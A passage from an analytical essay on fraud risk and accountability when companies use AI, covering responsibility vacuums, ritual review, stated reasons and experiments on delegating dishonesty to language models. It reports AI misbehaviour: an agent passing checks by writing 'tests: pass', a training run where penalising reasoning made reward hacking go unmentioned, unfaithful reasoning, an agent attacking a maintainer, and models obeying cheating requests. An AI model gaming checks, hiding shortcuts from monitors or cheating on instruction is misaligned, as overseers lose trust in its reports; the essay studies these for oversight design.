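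Employees sometimes use AI tools that nobody approved, a practice known as shadow AI. A clerk in accounts payable might paste a contract into a chatbot, ask whether a repair counts as urgent, and type the answer into the system. Even if the official software has a validator, that person doesn't know about the chatbot. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that an employee can adopt a new tool in minutes, while a new rule takes months or years. The UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into AI tools, but by then many already used them for drafting and correspondence. Salahuddin and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools. UpGuard sells products to manage such risks, so the figure deserves some caution.

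Validation can also lose its owner when staff leave. One of the experts in the hospital study can only afford to hire junior engineers, who leave for better-paid jobs once they have been trained and know the system. This loss matters more for AI than for most software, because a model can become less accurate when its surroundings change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. If someone validated a model in January and left in March, their report may be a poor guide to how the model performs in October.

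A computer scientist in the same study had worked in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher complained that the data made no sense. The cause was a fault rather than fraud, and it lasted even though the institution had no obvious reason to want wrong results.

Owens and colleagues suspect that some of the neglect is strategic, because institutions may escape liability for harm they can claim they never knew about. They take that motive mainly from earlier sociological work, and their interviews better support a simpler explanation, which is hurry. Nearly all the interviewees knew that models get worse over time, and one described colleagues who admit the problems and then say, "I don't want to be left behind."

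### The responsibility vacuum

It doesn't help to give someone the duty to check if the work arrives faster than they can understand it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse this problem in companies where AI agents write software. Automated tests run on each change to the code, and then a human reviewer has to approve the change before it goes into use. Romanchuk and Bondar define a responsibility vacuum as a state in which a decision took effect but no one had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. In symbols, a decision D falls into the vacuum if

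Occurred(D) and, for every person or body E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D)).

Authority is the formal right to make the decision, whether or not the reviewer understands it. Capacity, which is harder to achieve, is the ability to work out in the time available what went into the decision, what the system did with it and how the system could plausibly fail. An expert who lacks time or access to the code does not have capacity.

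The argument compares G, the number of decisions per day that need approval, with H, the number that a person can properly verify. While G is no larger than H, the reviewer can examine every decision and fairly be held responsible for each. A company can raise G almost without limit by running more agents, but it can raise H only by finding more human hours. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, which Romanchuk and Bondar call τ, the time per decision falls below the minimum that anyone needs to understand it.

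Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the reviewer then stops reading the code and relies on substitutes, such as a green tick from the automated tests. They call this ritual review, meaning that the reviewer still approves or rejects the code, but no longer on the basis of understanding it. The log shows a name and a date beside every decision either way, so an investigator cannot later tell from it which ones the reviewer understood.

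The substitutes may be worth very little. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, a program accepts an agent's work if the submitted text contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not any tests ran. If something goes wrong, the reviewer can point to the green tick, but the tick rests on the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar also predict that more automated checks will make matters worse, because a tick takes less time to read than code, and a reviewer with more ticks to look at will read less code. They distinguish this from complacency, the tendency to trust machines too much, because even a perfectly alert reviewer would run out of time.

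In this kind of vacuum, the company has a named reviewer who has the duty and authority to check but lacks the ability. Owens and colleagues had already used the phrase "responsibility vacuum" for a different problem in hospitals, where nobody had claimed the job of monitoring. An auditor could find the hospital's problem by asking who is in charge of monitoring, but would not find the software company's problem this way, because the company can name its reviewer.

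Romanchuk and Bondar present an argument but no measurements. They call their examples schematic and write that the vacuum "does not require empirical validation" because it follows from their assumptions. That is largely true, but partly because they define capacity so that anyone with far too many decisions to understand lacks it. It remains unclear how many companies are in this position, how large τ is in practice, and whether extra tests draw reviewers away from the code.

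Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that even partial verification is impossible beyond the threshold. This holds if the reviewer divides the day equally among all the decisions. But a reviewer could examine a few properly and let the rest through. Most individual decisions would then have no responsible person, though the checks might still expose a fraud that recurs every day. The paper's list of remedies allows for something like this. A company can slow the system to a human pace, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or let the system act on its own and accept liability for the results. How much the person responsible for a batch could achieve can partly be calculated.

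### What 40 checks a day can find

Suppose the invoice software classifies 1,000 invoices a day, five of them fraudulent. The company's one reviewer has 400 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes to compare an invoice with the contract and the repair record. The reviewer can therefore check 40 invoices a day, so the software's daily output (G) is 25 times what the reviewer can check (H). If the company required the reviewer to approve all 1,000 individually, each invoice would get 24 seconds, barely enough time to open the contract.

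The reviewer picks 40 invoices at random instead. Each fraudulent invoice then has a 4% chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all five on a given day is about 0.96⁵, or 0.82, so the reviewer sees at least one on about 18% of days. Over 20 working days there are 100 fraudulent invoices. The chance of missing them all is about 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%, so the reviewer has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one within the month.

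A reviewer may see a fraudulent invoice and not recognise it. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, each fraudulent invoice has a 0.8% chance of being caught, and the 20-day figure falls to 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The table gives the chance that the company's own checks have caught at least one fraudulent invoice.

| Working days | Reviewer recognises every fraud | Reviewer recognises one in five | No owner |
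|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| 5 | 64% | 18% | 0% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% | 0% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 91% | 0% |

If no one owns validation, the chance of it catching the scheme stays at zero however long the scheme runs, though a supplier might still complain. One person checking 4% of the invoices makes a very large difference, even if they aren't very good at it, because the scheme repeats and they get many chances to catch it. A one-off fraud would have a 96% chance of getting past the same reviewer.

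The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses invoices at random and that the fraudster can't influence the choice. If the reviewer looks only at invoices above a certain amount, a manager who knows the limit can keep the false categories below it, and the checks will find nothing. A fraud risk consultant told Zweers and colleagues that people who do understand a company's IT "can take a lot of advantage".

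It also assumes that the reviewer compares each invoice with the right evidence. The internal auditor in the invoice example looked only at the software's own categories, so they could check all 1,000 invoices every day and never find a false one.

The 55% figure holds only if each check has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing the trick. In practice, a reviewer who misses a trick once will probably miss it again. If one reviewer in five knows the trick and the other four never spot it, the chance of discovery within 20 days is only about 20%, and waiting longer barely raises it. Rotating reviewers would work better than giving the same reviewer more time.

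Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, argues that people examine AI output less closely because it looks polished. Drawing on research in aviation and healthcare, Bara adds that reviewers may get worse at finding errors as they do less of the underlying work themselves. Companies often adopt AI to save the time of their most skilled staff, who are also the people best able to check its output. Bara's main remedy is to give every AI output a named human owner, but nobody has tested the rules in a working team.

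The chance of checking a fraudulent invoice depends much more on the share of invoices that are fraudulent than on the total number. If the company grows to 10,000 invoices a day and the same share is fraudulent, the reviewer's 40 checks still reach a fraud on about 18% of days. If the number of fraudulent invoices stays at five a day, the daily chance falls to 2% and the 20-day chance to about 33%, even for a reviewer who recognises every fraud. Random checks therefore work best against a setting that affects many invoices, and often miss someone who uses it sparingly.

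Catching one invoice does not end the scheme. In 20 days the reviewer will see about four of the 100 fraudulent invoices, and each will look like an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who can only correct the category will correct it and move on. To stop the fraud, the reviewer has to be able to ask who changed the setting and get an answer.

### How common the gap is

The recent surveys cover companies' policies, monitoring and job titles. None of the figures below shows how many organisations have nobody with the duty, ability and authority to check an AI system's outputs. Several are taken from Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, who collected them to support a governance system they designed. Most of the original survey sponsors sell security products, audits or advice.

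The largest sample is in IBM's 2026 study of the cost of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute carried out across 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries. Among the breached organisations, 68% had no AI governance policy. The share that required the IT department's approval before anyone deployed an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%. Organisations can check AI outputs without a policy, or have a policy and not check them, so these figures are only a rough guide to how common checking is. Organisations that have suffered a breach may also have weaker controls than the rest.

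Two other surveys deal more directly with AI outputs. In March 2026 a consortium that includes the accounting firm EY reported that 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, outputs and the actions that AI systems take in other software. That probably overstates how many validate outputs, because a company can log every invoice category without comparing any of them with a contract. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security found 82% confidence among organisations in how they govern their AI agents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi write in one place that companies actively monitor only 47.1% of their agents, and in another that 47.1% go without active monitoring. On either reading, about half of the agents are not actively monitored, so the confidence looks misplaced.

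Some organisations cannot assign a validator to every AI system because they don't have a full list of them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an earlier review by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which found that only five of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their uses of AI.

In hospital interviews not tied to a commercial sponsor's product, Owens and colleagues found no example of a structured, well-resourced plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals that build their own models. But they interviewed only 21 experts, recruited partly through personal contacts, and do not claim that the results hold elsewhere.

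*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. The organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. In 91.5% of cases, the reports contained no evidence of accountability structures.

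The 5% is almost certainly too low as an estimate for all failures, because a company that catches a mistake early has no reason to tell a journalist. The 91.5% comes from an automated search for words such as "responsibility" and "investigation" in the reports, and a news story can easily leave out who was in charge. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that incidents found internally were about 17 times as likely to show at least partial compliance with the European Union's monitoring rule. Some of that difference comes from the method, because they judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light. They also removed scams and malicious misuse from the sample, so the study provides little evidence of how often a company's own checks catch deliberate fraud.

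## Approval without a duty to give reasons

An organisation can put someone in charge of a system without ever asking them to justify their decisions. Suppose the company in the invoice example appoints a head of payment systems who is competent, has enough time and can refuse any change to the software. The manager who wants to cut costs requests the new setting for repairs, the head of payment systems clicks "approve", and the suppliers lose money as before. The company can now name the person in charge, but neither that person nor the manager had to explain why clearly urgent repairs should count as routine.

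Zweers and colleagues mention this second gap only in passing and do not say what would count as a justification. One auditor they interviewed thought fraudsters increasingly manipulate IT systems as well as the figures. If so, organisations could sensibly start by asking for reasons when someone changes the settings.

### What it means to answer for a decision

Writing about the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens argued that "accountability" had become a catch-all for good intentions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he therefore defined it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a superior, or a body such as a court or an audit office.

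This definition excludes much of what is usually called accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular may examine it. An account that the actor was free to withhold does not qualify either. Bovens also insists that consequences must be possible, even if they rarely follow, since otherwise the actor is only passing on information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting a wrong put right.

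A justification requirement applies this relationship to a particular output, setting or approval. Bovens is mainly concerned with accounts that people give after the event, but a company can demand the reason before a setting takes effect. The power to refuse the setting still counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense, because his definition covers a forum that can veto a decision. In the invoice company, the manager would be the actor, and the forum might be a lawyer in purchasing who knows the repair contracts.

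Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *No One to Blame* to argue that some arrangements of people and AI systems leave nobody who could answer for what happened. They applied 20 diagnostic questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions they were looking for. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent operated under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. An invoice department is a much easier case, because the company knows who its managers are and could ask them for their reasons.

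### Logs, signatures and technical explanations

Companies that use AI often keep records that look like justifications. A log might show that on 14 March a manager raised the score at which a repair counts as urgent from 0.5 to 0.9. An investigator could use that entry to decide whom to interview, but it contains no reason for the change. A signature shows that somebody accepted the change, but it looks the same in a ritual review, where the approver has not understood what they approved.

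A technical explanation is easy to mistake for a justification. An engineer could show that the software classified a burst pipe as routine because it scored the repair 0.7, below the 0.9 cutoff. That explanation may be correct and complete, but it doesn't show whether the contract allows the company to pay the lower, routine rate for a burst pipe.

Someone can justify an output without knowing how the model reached it. If a contract pays the urgent rate only when the plumber arrives within four hours, and the plumber came the next day, then "routine" is the right label for the job, however the software produced it. A company that cannot explain its model can therefore still require reasons for what it does with the results.

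### How a stated reason can hinder fraud

Suppose the company requires anyone who changes a payment setting to write down why, and the lawyer in purchasing must accept the reason before the change takes effect. The manager cannot leave the reason blank, because the setting would then stay as it is. If the manager gives the true reason, that the company wants to pay less than it owes, the lawyer would either refuse the change or become an accomplice.

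So the manager writes that the suppliers agreed in January to a stricter definition of "urgent". This lie is riskier than the false label on an invoice, because the manager has to tell it to a lawyer who knows the subject and can expose it by asking to see the January letter.

If the lawyer doesn't ask, the manager's written reason stays on file. A year later, a supplier complains and an investigator looks for the letter. Without the written reason, the manager's best defence would have been that they honestly read a vague contract narrowly. That defence is hard to maintain after claiming in writing that there was an agreement. The record is also evidence of what the manager believed at the time.

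Having to write down a false reason might also deter some people. The embezzlers Cressey studied called their thefts "borrowing", but they only had to convince themselves. Someone who gives a reason on a form has to convince somebody else, which is harder unless the whole group already shares the excuse.

A vague reason defeats most of the purpose of requiring one. Nobody can check "to improve classification" against a letter, or easily contradict it later. McKinley, the bank's chief financial officer, recorded the money he stole as consulting or advertising. In a sense he gave a reason for every false entry, but it was nobody's job to ask him which consultant he meant.

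### Experiments on accountability

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people's judgements change when they know they will have to justify them. It examines when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." Accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they do not feel under pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

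Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model that helps explain these conditions. People who have not yet committed themselves and know what their audience thinks take the easy course of adopting a view it will accept. If they do not know what the audience thinks, they tend to think in more complex ways and look for weaknesses in their own position. People who have already committed themselves concentrate on defending what they did, a response called bolstering. A manager who knows that the reviewer cares only about costs will presumably write about costs. A reviewer who asks for reasons a month after the setting went live will mostly get a defence of it.

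Experienced professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was socially acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The National Academies, in a discussion of intelligence analysts, distinguish between accountability that changes what analysts say they think and accountability that changes how they think. Only the second does much to improve judgement. The first is still of some use against fraud, because a colleague can check only what someone has said.

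People can be required to justify how they reached a decision (process accountability) or to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, though they think this research overlooks some things, including how the people involved relate to one another. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, report three studies in which participants made judgements from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but this advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another.

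Checking a repair against a list of contract terms seems closer to the simpler task, while an experienced buyer's sense that something is odd about a supplier is probably closer to the harder one. Having to explain a method may not improve that sense.

Fraud is another reason for a company to ask how a result was achieved. In the invoice example, repair costs fell as ordered, so a company that asks only about the result rewards the manager for the fraud. It could ask about a better result, such as the share of invoices in the right category, but then somebody has to check the categories.

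The experiments support asking for reasons early and choosing carefully who will hear them. They are weaker evidence that requiring reasons deters fraud, because they mostly measure how well people judge, and someone committing fraud may have judged the situation accurately. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), writing about American intelligence agencies, call accountability "more mantra than panacea", and companies probably shouldn't treat it as a cure-all either.

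### Reasons that people write to fit a decision

One objection to requiring reasons is that people decide first and find a reason afterwards. Research on bolstering suggests that they often do, and a manager who has promised to cut costs is already committed before opening the form.

This matters less than it seems to, because the requirement can work even if the stated reason is not the real one. The lawyer can find out whether the suppliers agreed to a stricter definition. If they did, the new setting is correct, even if the manager only wanted to please the finance director. The company loses a reliable account of the manager's motives, but it could never count on a form to provide one.

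The objection is stronger where the contract is vague. The manager can then pick a defensible reading of "urgent" without believing it, and there is no missing letter to expose the lie. Such a reading is no defence for someone who did not believe it, but an investigator still has to prove the disbelief. The defence could use a careful paragraph dated the day of the change as evidence of honest belief, so the requirement could help the manager. The lawyer could reduce this danger by asking whether the suppliers had seen this reading of the contract, since a manager who believed it would have little reason to hide it from them.

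### Reasons that AI writes

Writing a false reason used to take some effort and some knowledge of the contracts. Now a manager can get a language model to write a fluent defence of the new setting within seconds. If the manager signs it, it is still the manager's own statement, so it can still be a lie that someone later contradicts. But the lawyer can no longer infer much from fluent writing about whether anyone thought about the decision.

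The company could also have the software attach a reason to each of its 1,000 daily classifications. Reading these would leave the reviewer less time to compare invoices with contracts, so it would be worthwhile only if the reasons reliably showed why the software chose each category.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful. Researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they must test faithfulness indirectly, and different tests can give different results.

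One test is to add a misleading hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions with hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. These models write out their reasoning before giving the user an answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint to a wrong answer, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. The share with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from under 20% to almost 95% across models.

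Young searched for keywords, including common ones such as "source" and "pattern", so the exact figures deserve some caution. But a company that keeps only the answers would probably lose many of the clues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give misleading reasons without any planted hint, sometimes justifying an answer without disclosing a systematic bias behind it.

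There is also evidence in favour of AI-written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

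(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, accuracy has risen by 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20%. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones.

The explanations are informative, but they leave most of the observer's errors uncorrected, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

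A company may find it more useful to check whether the stated reason is true than whether it is faithful to how the model reached its decision. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer quiz questions and explain why they rejected one of the options. The explanations often cited a fact as missing from the option's description, but in about 32% of the specific claims of this kind, the fact was there. Anyone with the description could have noticed this without knowing how the model works, just as the lawyer in purchasing can look for the January letter.

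The reviewer also needs to see the instructions the model was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a source text they had been told to follow. In 65% of the reasoning texts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A reviewer would see what looked like responsible reasoning, and could recognise the departure only by checking the original instruction. Asking the model again later cannot replace these records. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give a different explanation for the same input on another run.

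### What happens when the penalty falls on the reason

An incident at Google suggests a danger in punishing bad reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning.

The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026). During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the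 penalty was probably the cause. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Employees differ from language models, so the comparison has limits. Still, if a company reprimands anyone who gives "to meet the cost target" as a reason but never checks the invoices, its managers may keep the setting and write a different reason. Bovens is right that an account without possible consequences is only information. Those consequences should follow from what the manager did or from a false statement, not merely from admitting an awkward motive. The company also needs evidence other than the stated reason. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports the same problem in AI safety, where monitoring can fail if it relies mainly on the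 model's reasoning.

### What a useful requirement contains

The reason has to be specific enough that it could be false, and it has to refer to something outside the software. "Clause 4 limits the urgent rate to plumbers who arrive within four hours, and the new setting applies that limit" meets this standard because the lawyer can read clause 4 and check a few repairs against it, which isn't possible with a reason like "Improves accuracy". A named person has to give the reason as their own before the change takes effect, even if an AI system drafted it.

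The person who receives the manager's reason for a setting needs access to the contract and to the instructions given to the software. They must be able to refuse, and ideally they should not have the same cost target as the manager or let the manager know in advance which arguments they like. The company should keep refused requests as well as accepted ones, because together they can show that a manager gave three different reasons for the same setting and succeeded with the third. Somebody also has to compare a sample of accepted reasons later with what the company actually paid.

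All this would be far too slow for 1,000 invoices a day. But a company might change its payment settings only a few times a month, and the lawyer could then spend an hour on each request. One bad setting can affect thousands of invoices, so that hour is probably more useful than an hour reading the software's own explanations.

Requiring reasons is more difficult when a system keeps learning, because its behaviour can change without anyone requesting it. For the billing software that learns to exaggerate diagnoses, the company would have to ask why the developers rewarded it for approved claims. After each check of patient files, the company would also have to ask the head of billing why the software should stay in use.

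## Whether the opportunity lies in the organisation or the technology

In step 3 of their argument, Zweers and colleagues claim that the opportunity for fraud comes from the organisation, not the technology. If some of it comes from the technology, a company could assign every duty correctly and still be exposed to fraud.

### The case for blaming the organisation

Suppose two companies buy the same invoice software, and a manager at each has the settings changed so that urgent repairs count as routine. At the first company, someone in purchasing compares a few dozen invoices a day with the contracts and can demand to know who changed a setting. Nobody at the second company has this job. Because the software is the same, the difference in oversight explains why the first company will probably discover the scheme within weeks while the second may never discover it.

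The ACFE's 2026 figures also suggest that the opportunity lies in the organisation. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, by the accounting firm Porte Brown, attributes 70% of the frauds to a lack of controls, an override of existing controls or a lack of management review. Organisations with management review had a median loss 55% lower than those without it. But the investigators were asked which control weakness contributed to the fraud, so technology was unlikely to emerge as the main cause.

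Two companies might both leave invoice categories unchecked, but one uses software and the other has ten clerks sort the invoices by hand. At the second company, a manager who wants repairs mislabelled has to persuade the clerks, and one of them might refuse or tip off a supplier. Oversight is equally bad at both companies, so this time the difference in opportunity comes from the technology.

Both comparisons are sound, because the fraud can happen only when something produces the false categories and no one stops it. It is more useful to ask how much fraud changes when a company changes only one of these conditions.

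### Opacity as a separate condition

Zweers and colleagues themselves offer one rival to the institutional view. They hold that a model's opacity can hide fraud even in a well-governed company, because a competent validator could fail to see that the model is cheating.

The invoice scheme would be harder to trace if the manager left the settings alone and had the software retrained on invoices from a year when the company wrongly paid plumbers the routine rate for many emergencies. The software would learn to repeat the underpayment. The manager could describe the retraining as maintenance, and the log would contain no suspicious setting. An engineer looking through the model's millions of internal numbers could not identify the one that causes the underpayment.

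A validator could still catch this by comparing the labels with the contracts. Anyone who can look up the right answer can detect the error, even though opacity hides its cause.

Some outputs have no right answer to look up. If a lender's model rates a risky applicant as safe, the lender may not find out for years, and a single default proves little because safe borrowers also default sometimes. Checking such outputs is slow, so being unable to see inside the model matters much more.

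Each of the four people Zweers and colleagues interviewed gave an argument for and an argument against making opacity a separate condition. The fraud risk consultant thought that a system too complex to audit makes the risk invisible, which goes beyond opportunity, but also that people can exploit AI like any other weak process and that a lack of technical knowledge "still fits within the opportunity element". The senior director liked that a separate name forces auditors to look at blind spots, but feared that a vague label would confuse teams without technical training.

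The senior associate in finance argued that an AI system's design creates blind spots beyond those of its users, but valued the simplicity of the triangle and expected a fourth condition to make it harder to use. The former auditor made the strongest case for separating opacity from opportunity, arguing that fraud might happen "because no one can see the system at all", but doubted that most audit teams had the skills to assess opacity. Without those skills, the new condition would have little practical value. According to Zweers and colleagues, the consultant and the director favoured keeping opacity within opportunity, while the other two favoured separating it.

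Most of the objections are about whether the diamond is convenient for auditors, and they could all be correct even if opacity were a distinct cause of fraud. Only the director's objection matters for step 3: "If a system is complex or unclear, that creates space to act unnoticed". The director is right under the usual, broad definition of opportunity, but under that definition some opportunity comes from the model, so opportunity is not purely institutional. Zweers and colleagues can call it institutional only because they have already moved its technical part into a fourth condition.

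It's also unclear how much of the opacity is technical. Zweers and colleagues distinguish three kinds of auditor access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, such as training data sources, internal test results and records of earlier versions.

Most voluntary audits rely on black-box access, often because the company or its vendor chose it, and a contract could change that. In the retraining example, the paperwork would show which year's invoices the manager picked, and an auditor could ask why. Much of what auditors experience as opacity may therefore be institutional. Some opacity would remain even with fuller access, because an auditor can have a model's internal numbers and still not understand what they do.

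The survey that the ACFE published with SAS found that 82% of respondents considered explainability or auditability important when adopting generative AI, but only 6% felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions. Some of those models may be impossible to explain, while others may have documentation available that the respondents' employers never requested. The survey can't distinguish between these cases.

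### Experiments on asking a machine to cheat

A second rival view is that AI itself creates the opportunity, because it makes dishonesty easier to request and then carries out the request. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, provides the most detailed evidence. The research comprised 13 experiments across four main studies, with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

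The first two studies used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many US cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

In the first study, 597 people in the United States were split at random into four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. The second group wrote the program a rule for each number on the die. The third chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on (honest, sometimes inflated or always six). The fourth set its goal on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those who could delegate did so. The shares of honest participants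 were almost the same in both studies.

| Who or what reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Write a rule that turns, say, a 2 into a 6 | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose a set with inflated reports | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | Turn the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

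Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them get the money without spelling out the lie. The researchers had not expected the drop in the group that wrote rules, whose members did have to spell it out.

The 15% figure makes the dial look somewhat worse than it was, because anyone who moved it even one step from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But between a third and a half of the cheats in that group turned it all the way to profit. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

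Oversight was equally absent in every group, since nobody penalised false reports, yet honesty fell from 95% to 15%. This counts against the view that weak oversight alone explains fraud, but less against step 3, which is only about opportunity. People who reported their own rolls could have entered ten sixes just as safely as people with the dial could choose profit. The dial gave its users a better excuse, known in the fraud triangle as rationalisation. A manager who tells the invoice software to minimise repair costs has the same excuse, which they would lack if they wrote a rule to pay the routine rate for burst pipes.

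### Whether people and machines obey

The third study bears more directly on opportunity because it tested whether people who want to cheat can find a person or a machine to do it for them. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task in plain language, once for a human and once for a chatbot. Then 975 other people and OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out the instructions. The human agents earned a bonus for following them.

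People and GPT-4 almost always followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, such as "please cheat for the maximum", people obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for the machine and vice versa, so differences in wording don't explain it. The people writing the instructions were not significantly more likely to request cheating from the chatbot than from a human. About a quarter of instructions were dishonest, far fewer than with the dial.

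The fourth study used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed 26% of instructions to cheat fully, and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. People were no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse to cheat at all, as both were completely honest in 35% of cases. However, 39% of the human agents cheated less than instructed by declaring part of the income, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

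Still, these results suggest that a company may lose a safeguard when software replaces its clerks. Suppose the manager needs five clerks to mislabel repairs, and each independently has a 42% chance of agreeing, as in the die-roll task. The chance that all five agree is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. With software, the manager needs only one instruction to succeed. Five real clerks would probably all agree more often than this, since they influence each other and the manager can make their working lives unpleasant. But even one clerk who refuses might tell somebody, and the company would not have listed this safeguard among its controls.

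Spreadsheets already applied dishonest formulas as reliably as honest ones, but language models can now do work that used to require clerks to read and judge each invoice. Köbis and colleagues point out that the models may also leave better evidence, because a written instruction to a machine is easier to find later than a spoken one to an employee.

People who want to cheat can also do so without giving any instructions, by choosing an agent that is already dishonest. In a supplementary study, participants saw agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, a company could end up with a dishonest system by picking the invoice software that produced the lowest repair bills in a trial.

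### What the guardrails did

Köbis and colleagues also tested three guardrails, short messages meant to stop a model from cheating. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third banned misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's request.

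Without a guardrail message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. (GPT-4's earlier figure of 93% came from a different sample of instructions.) Any of the three guardrail messages, in either position, made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, all three messages worked fairly well at the end of the request, except with Llama.

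This is some of the best evidence for the institutional view, because the same model behaved very differently under different controls. But the most reliable control was also the least practical. Someone has to foresee the particular fraud, write a ban that names it and attach the ban to every request, including those from the person who wants to cheat. The manager in the invoice example could change the settings, and might be able to delete the ban as well. So whether a guardrail works depends partly on who the organisation allows to edit it.

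All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The general message was also very mild, only a single sentence about fairness. A company could write better instructions and have a person check the results.

### What a laboratory task can show about organisations

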